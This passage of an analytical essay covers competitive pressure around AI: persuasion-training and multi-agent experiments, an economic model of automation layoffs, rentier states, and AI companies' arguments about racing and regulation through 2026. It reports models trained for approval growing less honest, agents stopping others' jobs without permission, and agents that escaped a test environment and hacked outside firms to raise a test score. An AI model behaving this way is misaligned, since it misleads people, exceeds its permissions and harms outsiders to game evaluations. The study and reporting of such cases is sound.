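Experiments can test small parts of the argument. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages or social media posts that would win over an audience. A third model simulated 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winning versions and, in one of two methods, also on the reasons the simulated people gave.

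With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56 per cent of the time. Real people preferred them at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent.

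The harm did not always increase. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8 per cent to 5.5 per cent. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by demographic details such as age and income instead of biographies, populist language and misrepresentation still rose, but on average election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. With the original audience, Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading even though they won hardly more often. This suggests that some of the change came from the training itself and not from any competitive advantage in lying.

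An honest seller facing Llama's trained pitches would get about 44 per cent of the choices instead of 50, losing about an eighth of its sales. That could ruin a firm with no slack. But the checks found no misrepresentation in more than 97 per cent of the trained pitches, so most of the advantage probably came from better writing. A seller could train its model in the same way, remove the false claims and keep nearly all the customers. A monopolist that trained its AI on customers' approval might get the same side effects. The experiment shows that training for approval can make a model less honest, but not that competition forces a firm to accept this.

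*Worse Together* is about AI agents that act for different people who share a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues compared two arrangements: a single agent serving everyone, and a team in which each person had their own agent. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. The team achieved 30 per cent when its members could send messages and 7 per cent when they could not.

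Inaction was a problem as well as rivalry. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as their teams grew from 4 members to 16. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen stopped or shrank others' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced better results, so the most aggressive agents did not do the group the most harm.

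Simple rules repaired much of the damage. In a simulated clinic where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. The agents mostly needed to know that they should book the patient. Their problem was therefore different from that of Marx's mill owners, whom better instructions would not have helped.

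A traffic experiment shows the difference between bad coordination and compulsion even more clearly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey lengthened from 64 minutes to 95. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, whereas an owner in the example of the two mills would have lost money by doing so.

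None of these experiments includes firms going bankrupt, owners deciding how closely to supervise AI systems, or successful firms growing at the expense of others, and the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on all three. A closer test would simulate a market of AI-run firms over many rounds, have some of them pay for human checks, and count how many of those survived. This test would still leave out elections, strikes and new laws, and it would have to assume how much the checks cost and how many expensive mistakes they prevent. Companies that already use AI agents could supply those figures from their own accounts.

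## What follows if production no longer needs people, 2018–2026

A haulage firm that dismisses its contract checkers saves their wages, but the checkers spent those wages on other firms' goods and paid taxes that funded public services. While the firm needed them, they could also put pressure on it by refusing to work.

People's work has restrained owners and rulers in several ways. An employer loses output every day a strike lasts. Workers with rare skills can threaten to leave. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Firms as a group need wage earners as customers, even though no single firm has a reason to pay its own workers more. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and have sometimes had to offer them something in return. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly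 all men over 21, many of whom had fought in the war without the right to vote.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what would happen if a country's output and military strength no longer depended on the size of its population. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and little reason to support the people whom machines had replaced. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe.

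In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel doubt that democracy has to end this way. People who aren't needed to produce anything can still have power because they are able to destroy things. Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep enough of this power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to cause a disaster. It seems a poor substitute for a strike, which workers can call off once the employer gives way. Nobody can recall a virus after its release, and a government has strong reason to disarm people who might release one.

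### States that live on oil

The nearest existing cases are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other resources and so need little tax from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces.

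Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this "resource curse" in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so they followed the same countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found that governments did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long period obscures a change in who profited from oil. Until the 1970s foreign companies took much of the profit, and the harm to democracy appears only after governments took control of the industry.

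If Andersen and Ross are right, the outcome depends on whether the government itself collects the money. Earlier institutions probably matter too, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one.

Oil states are only partial evidence, because they still need workers. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of the work, and the government can deport those who cause trouble. Rulers also still fear their citizens. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi government promised about $130 billion in extra spending, much of it on housing and jobs. A government that doesn't need people's work or taxes may still share its income with them if they can threaten its survival.

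### The layoff trap

Oil states sell abroad, so they don't need their citizens as customers either, but most firms depend on wage earners somewhere as customers. Luxemburg and Tugan-Baranovsky argued over whether capital could grow without workers' spending. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model (*The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026), firms don't stop automating in time, even though they can all see the loss of customers coming.

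A number of identical firms, N, sell the same product. Each can give any share of its tasks to AI, and each automated task costs one worker a job. AI is cheaper than the worker, but each further task is harder to automate. Dismissed workers replace part of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend part of their income on the firms' product, and owners spend nothing on it. For each automated task, the firms together lose sales of

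ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that the worker replaces, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the product. All the firms sell at the same price, so the loss spreads evenly among them. The firm that dismissed the worker bears only ℓ/N.

Suppose that a worker earns £100 a day and AI does the job for £30. The worker replaces £30 of the lost wage and would have spent half of the other £70 on the industry's goods, so the industry loses £35 in sales. If there are seven firms, each loses £5. The firm that automated the task saves £70 and loses £5, so it gains £65 before the cost of fitting AI into its work. Suppose this cost is close to nothing for the easiest task and rises by £1 with each further hundredth of the firm's tasks. The firm then automates 65 per cent of them. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole £35 and stop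 at 35 per cent. (The proportions match an illustration in the paper, but the amounts in pounds are added.)

| Firms in the industry | Lost sales borne by the automating firm, per task | Tasks automated | Daily gain in profit per 1,000 original jobs | Workers' daily income per 1,000 original jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £35 | 35% | £6,125 | £75,500 |
| 2 | £17.50 | 52.5% | £4,594 | £63,250 |
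| 7 | £5 | 65% | £1,625 | £54,500 |
| 35 | £1 | 69% | £345 | £51,700 |

More competition makes the result worse, because each firm passes more of the damage on to its rivals. Owners still gain from automation in this example, but with 35 firms they get only about 6 per cent of what they would have earned through joint restraint.

Owners can also end up worse off than if AI had never arrived. Suppose AI costs £60 a day, installing it costs nothing, and dismissed workers find no other income. Each automated job then saves £40 a day but costs the industry £50 a day in sales. If the industry has seven firms, the one that automates the job bears only about £7 of that loss, so each firm automates everything, whatever the others do. Once all seven have done so, each is £10 a day worse off for every job it used to have. The two mills faced the same dilemma, except that their price fell because they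 made more yarn, whereas here it falls because customers have less money.

Better AI widens the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them as a group. If AI also produces more per task than a worker did, each firm hopes to take sales from the others, but these gains cancel out when they all expand.

### Why the remedy is a tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge six remedies by whether they change what a firm gains from automating one more task. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever the firm does, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. A universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, adds the same amount to spending no matter how many people firms dismiss. If five of the seven firms agreed to limit automation, they would take £25 of the £35 into account and automate 45 per cent of their tasks, but any of them could earn more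 by breaking the agreement.

Retraining workers and giving them shares in their firms both narrow the gap by restoring some of the lost spending, but only a tax on each automated task closes it. In the first example, the tax would be £30, the part of the lost sales that falls on the other six firms. The gain from automating would drop from £65 to £35 before installation costs, and each firm would stop automating at 35 per cent.

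The finding that only a tax works depends on dismissed workers not finding jobs that pay as well as their old ones. If they did, retraining would also close the gap in the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think workers are unlikely to find such jobs, because those who lost their jobs in the past had large and lasting drops in earnings.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs* that the model defines basic income as a fixed sum that cannot affect firms' decisions, so the conclusion follows from the definition. He is right about the definition, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying their result to every kind of basic income. Santens also argues that people with a secure income could afford to retrain or wait for a better job, and so would recover more of their lost wages. That is still an open question. He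 cites Alaska, where a yearly payment to every resident has not reduced employment overall, but that payment is far too small to live on.

The model also assumes that owners buy nothing from the industry and that the money firms pay for AI never returns as demand. In an extension where owners spend half their profits on the product, the seven firms automate about 61 per cent of their tasks instead of 65, so the gap narrows but does not close. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a model with many industries would show a larger problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in the others. But spending by owners and AI suppliers would reach other industries too, so the problem might equally be smaller.

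Falling prices are another possible remedy. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht responded to a similar scenario, a spiral of layoffs and lost sales with no natural brake. He argued that prices are the brake, because people buy more when goods get cheaper. Prices do fall in the layoff trap, far enough for everything to sell. The industry produces as much as before, and customers buy all of it for less money. Cheaper goods prevent a glut but leave each firm with the same reason to automate too much. Because prices fall, a loss measured in money also overstates the loss of goods.

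### Who else could buy

Owners, other firms or governments could buy what dismissed workers can no longer afford, as in the older dispute over workers' spending. Machines are already a source of demand in one sense, because firms buy chips and electricity for them.

Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, identifies two ways AI may be supporting demand in the United States. Shareholders spend some of their gains from rising share prices, and firms are investing heavily in buildings, equipment and software. Both depend on hopes of future profit, so this support could disappear quickly.

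In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model a similar loss of demand in a whole economy with a central bank. Workers spend all their wages, while rich owners save much of their income, so automation can reduce spending and cause a slump. If the bank cuts interest rates enough, firms invest in the new machines and the slump becomes a boom.

Monetary policy has limits. At first, automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires real wages to fall. Money wages fall slowly, so prices have to rise. Later, weak spending by workers may require an interest rate below zero, which central banks can't easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore also recommend employment subsidies, which lower employers' costs and raise workers' incomes.

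If they are right, the loss of workers' spending would do little to slow automation, because a government can replace that spending whether or not it helps the people who lost their wages.

### Wages and growth after full automation

Many models of full automation assume that everything gets sold and are used to study who receives the income. In a 2019 chapter, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that machines able to replace workers could make everyone better off if the winners compensated the losers, but that markets alone would not bring this about. They also raised the possibility that machines would compete with people for scarce resources until wages no longer covered the cost of living.

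Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that enough computing power can do any job. Once computers do all the work that growth depends on, output grows as fast as the stock of computing power. People may still work, especially in jobs that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or live performance. But no employer will pay them more than it would cost to have computers do the same work.

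Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing power. If the economy also has 100 units of actual computing power, workers receive half of all income. If it has 9,900, they receive 1 per cent, though their wages buy as much as before. A general strike would reduce output by half in the first case and by 1 per cent in the second. Restrepo compares this with today's economy, which would collapse if half of us stopped working.

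Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before full automation, although some workers could lose. He argues that a group of workers could always go back to producing in the old way among themselves, so the new economy must pay them at least as much. The argument fails if they need land or energy and the automated economy can outbid them for it, as Korinek and Stiglitz feared. Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of both, which would limit the damage.

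Trammell and Patel ask who would own the machines. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, each piece earned less and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Robots that need no one to operate them would remove this limit on concentration, and nearly all income would go to owners.

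Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything), Trammell and Patel put American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of listed shares above 0.9. They recommend a worldwide tax on capital with higher rates for the rich. A single country would struggle to impose one, because investors could put new money elsewhere. If capital earned 100 per cent a year, an investor with equal holdings in two countries could, after one year, have twice as much in the lower-tax country.

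Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the essay's many assumptions are hard to keep apart, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital. These details matter. For example, if a robot lasted only three years, its owner would have to set aside about a third of its price each year to replace it.

### Would the owners stay in charge?

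These models assume that people keep owning the machines. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a May 2024 essay that owners who contribute nothing but capital would gradually lose control, even if everything stayed peaceful. His example is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution. It was ideally placed to own the factories and railways too, but within one or two centuries it had become a minor force.

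Millidge thinks the same causes would operate again. The new wealth took forms that landowners did not understand, and much of it came from new firms that needed little of their money. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do. He adds that small losses would be enough to displace the old owners. If 1 per cent of their share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, they have half of the total after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. He expects the newcomers this time to be AI systems.

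But the aristocracy lost its position to other people. Industrialists could own factories, sign contracts and leave property to their children. No legal system now gives an AI system these rights, so whatever it earns belongs to the person or company that runs it. Wealth that one owner loses therefore goes to another. The law is not a complete safeguard, because a person could hold property on an AI system's behalf, or a government could change the rules. But somebody would have to do either of these things, because growth alone would not bring them about.

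Owners could also use AI to keep control. Shareholders know little about their companies partly because checking is slow and expensive. An AI system that followed their instructions could read every contract and identify managers who were enriching themselves. It could also search for promising new firms, which few eighteenth-century landowners could do.

Millidge concedes that people could keep long-term control if AI agents strictly followed human instructions, and he sees little direct economic reason to build agents that don't. He worries more about accidents, hostile users and owners who gradually allow their systems more independence. Keeping control this way depends on the agents' obedience, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

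Millidge's calculation also measures shares rather than living standards. Like the easygoing spinners, owners could lose most of their share while growing richer, and Millidge expects most people to live much better during this period. Owners would lose influence over the economy long before they lost their comfort, if they lost it at all.

### The owner's own job

Marx described machines that took over the worker's skill, but in his account people still made the owner's decisions. He noted that salaried managers ran large companies while shareholders collected an income. Those managers were people, however, and someone still had to decide how much profit to reinvest, which Marx had called the owner's deliberate act.

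AI could take over this decision too, along with choosing investments and founding new firms. Trammell and Patel imagine a time "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". An owner who delegates a decision can usually take it back, but he may arrange things so that his heirs can't. Rich families already set up trusts that leave wealth to their descendants without letting them spend it quickly. Trammell and Patel expect AI to make such commitments easier to keep.

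Suppose a trust and a family fortune start out equal and both earn 30 per cent a year. The trust pays out 5 per cent of its capital each year, and the family spends half its income. After 30 years the family is 66 times as rich as it was, but it has only about 8 per cent of the combined wealth. The trust holds the rest, and its beneficiaries have no power to stop it growing.

Marx's spinner had to reinvest to keep his mill, but he could choose to spend the money and lose the mill. The heirs to such a trust would not have that choice. A legislature could restore it by limiting how long trusts may last, as English law has done for centuries.

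### How far automation has gone

The Remote Labor Index tests how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. It contains 240 projects worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent.

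This is very fast progress, but the average project is worth only $600. The index leaves out physical work and much of what employees do, such as noticing that something needs doing and dealing with the consequences later. Some of the improvement came from better software around the models. Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about 84 per cent of the projects.

The effect on jobs is harder to measure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and that companies named AI as a main cause in over half the cases. The cuts fell mainly on customer support, operations and middle management. In February 2026 the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. Early research suggests AI is affecting entry-level workers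 most.

Companies' own explanations are weak evidence, since a firm that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI. And 100,000 jobs are less than a tenth of 1 per cent of American employment. But layoff counts miss the people whom employers never hired, which matters most for beginners.

None of these figures shows that the layoff trap has begun. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say it would require larger and faster job losses than had occurred when they wrote, in March 2026, and that its distinctive sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs. White-collar workers could lose bargaining power well before that, because an employer who can leave a vacancy unfilled has less reason to give way when someone threatens to resign.

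## AI developers who say their rivals leave them no choice, 2023–2026

The companies that build AI systems say they are under pressure too. Several of their leaders have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they keep building it and usually give competition from a rival as the reason.

### Explanations before the summer of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter urging every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. None of the leading laboratories paused. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he founded an AI company, xAI.

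Anthropic had already tried waiting on its own. It finished the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic kept its place in the industry even though it had lost the chance to be first by waiting.

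Other leaders have said that AI is moving faster than they would like. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer if it had been up to him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would also prefer slower progress, but that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the race would be between himself and Hassabis, and the two of them could work something out.

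Companies also revised their safety rules to account for rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might loosen its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would do so only if it disclosed the change publicly and the overall risk did not rise much. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back more capable models until its safeguards were ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors kept advancing.

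These statements mix the two excuses of Steinbeck's tractor driver, that he would lose his living if he refused and that refusing would not save the house. Anthropic has relied heavily on the second. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name, quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. Even if this is right, it does not show that Anthropic is unable to pause.

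### From the employees' letter to Congress

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

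A week later, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. This was a much smaller request than a slowdown. On the first day, 1,134 people signed, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and a few days later the count was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI supported the letter, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

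Amodei asked for more on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down at once. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents had behaved like a fanatical group that a more capable version could turn into a disaster. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee.
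2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the second needed the whole industry and some help from government, because parts of it were "legally challenging". Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Hassabis also backed the call.

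David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). On 29 September Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Its terms were outside evaluators, board oversight and self-policing (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it a start.

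At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of the most advanced work. One speed limit would be a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to benefit themselves.

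*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
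| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to outsiders, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of Amodei's proposals for regulating AI is law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democrats, who take over both houses of Congress in January, to be more willing to legislate.

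### What a company would lose by stopping

A company that stopped improving its models could lose staff, customers and capital. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The episode showed that a board with full legal authority could lose almost all of a company's staff in a weekend. It doesn't prove that staff would desert a company for being cautious, because the dispute was not openly about the speed of development.

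Customers can also leave quickly, since switching models is often easy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's public share-offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when its models compared less well with OpenAI's, but its revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months. Falling a little behind therefore slowed Anthropic's growth without reversing it, though a year's pause might do much more damage. Anthropic evidently thinks it would, since on Mowshowitz's reading it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to speed up its own research.

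The strongest pressure may come from spending that companies have already committed to. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times as much. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company with such commitments has to keep growing to pay for them, and its hardware costs money even when it isn't training anything, as the Sandersons' furnaces did when they stood idle.

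But Anthropic chose to sign those contracts. It expected rivals to buy the computing power if it did not, so competition partly explains the choice. Signing the contracts also made the later claim of having no room to slow down more accurate than it had been before. The shoe manufacturer who pays himself a large dividend just before a price cut is in a similar position.

### How much room the companies have

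Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, so its running costs were about $15 billion. Its cash would cover those costs for nearly nine quarters with no revenue. This is a rough estimate because "adjusted" figures leave out some costs and the company's commitments will grow. But a company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. Anthropic could very probably afford a pause of several months, though a permanent halt looks ruinous on the same figures.

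Companies have used this kind of slack. OpenAI paused training after the July breach. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, which Epoch AI later examined in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Two months after the limited release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

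In its costliest refusal, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Department of War declared it a supply-chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. A firm with scruples is supposed to lose business to its rivals in this way. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that customers might delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute. Courts have since ruled both for and against the designation. Yet Anthropic kept growing, which suggests that it could afford to lose a very large customer over a principle,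 at least in a boom.

Anthropic's founders also have more protection than most managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders who wanted faster growth would find it hard to replace the founders. But customers can still leave, and lease payments still fall due. OpenAI's nonprofit board could not make full use of its formal powers in 2023.

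Employees are the other group with power over the companies. Amodei says many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they explained this to the firms they had turned down, those firms became more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. If he is right, competition for staff can push a company towards caution as well as speed.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, drew a different conclusion in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). A month earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers who stay can answer that someone less careful would take their job, but this excuse, which Glover examined, is weakest for people with rare skills, especially if they leave together. Following Bengio's advice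 could also leave the companies with the people who worry least. Anthropic told investors that its models already write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a walkout may stop less of the work each year.

### Lobbying for and against rules

A company that says its rivals leave it no choice should want a law that binds all of them, itself included. The companies' records on such laws differ a great deal.

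Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to prevent catastrophic harm, arguing that such rules should be federal. In May 2025 Altman told senators that having to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and campaigns against stricter state laws. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders again asked for limits. They may have sincerely changed their minds, and the July breach would be a good reason to. But one more statement is weak evidence of that, because they have supported binding rules in general and opposed them when they were about to pass.

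Anthropic has been more consistent. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill that became law, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards. This support made it enemies in the White House. It could still be self-interested, because a company already known for caution may benefit from laws that require it.

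Critics on the left and right both make this point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. In a newsletter on the same essay, Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's share sale. He also objects to comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can punish banks. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects that an expensive race had simply become a poor sales pitch.

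*Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026), a sceptical article in The Patriot Post, argues that rules give an advantage to the companies that help write them. Another of the site's articles, *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, argues against the idea that companies need relief from antitrust law before they can slow down, and calls the result of such relief a cartel.

Sacks and his allies are right that no law stops Anthropic from slowing down alone. But a joint slowdown may well be illegal, because it would be an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce. It would also harm customers, as the two mills' agreement on a ten-hour day would have done. Both Amodei's request for government help and the suspicion of it are therefore reasonable.

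Congress would have to write the details that determine whether his plan protects the leading company. A compulsory wait that began when one company made a much stronger model would bind that company first and give the others time to catch up. A limit on every company near the frontier would instead preserve their current ranking. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so small firms avoid those duties until they become serious rivals.

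### The potters' petition and the calls of 2026

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column quoted in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), calls it strange for businesses to beg for limits on competition. It is unusual, but the Staffordshire potters did it in 1863. Like the AI companies, they were large firms that a law might have helped against smaller rivals.

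The likeness is weaker when it comes to who started the race. The potters inherited a trade that had employed children for generations, whereas the leaders of today's AI companies built their industry within about ten years. Several of them entered it because they distrusted whoever was ahead. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk set up xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each newcomer could say that a more careful developer would make the technology safer, but each also became another rival for the others to cite.

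The potters' limits were also easier to enforce, because an inspector could look at a clock and count the children. An AI company can do much of its most important work on models that no outsider has seen, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. The potters also knew that their customers would still want plates, whereas an AI company that accepts a speed limit has to trust that no laboratory beyond Congress's authority, such as one in China, will overtake it.

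### Whether states are freer than firms

The US government has shown that it can stop an AI company almost immediately. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary system giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and calls the result licensing in practice.

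Anthropic survived 19 days without its best models. This is some evidence that competition leaves developers room to pause, though customers may tolerate a short interruption but not a year-long one. The episode is stronger evidence that the government can slow development. No company could have imposed the same delay on a rival, but a government that can withdraw two models can also make every American developer wait, which it did not do. In September, when the heads of several of those companies asked for a slowdown, Trump complained of "very negative forces" that exaggerated the danger, and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither he nor Congress was rushing to act.

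Developers usually defend this choice by pointing to China. Amodei shares the concern. He thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls on chips. His proposal assumes that America's lead gives it some time to spare. If the lead is eight months and each new generation of models has to wait 75 days, the waits add up to seven and a half months after three generations. That would use up almost all of the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down as well.

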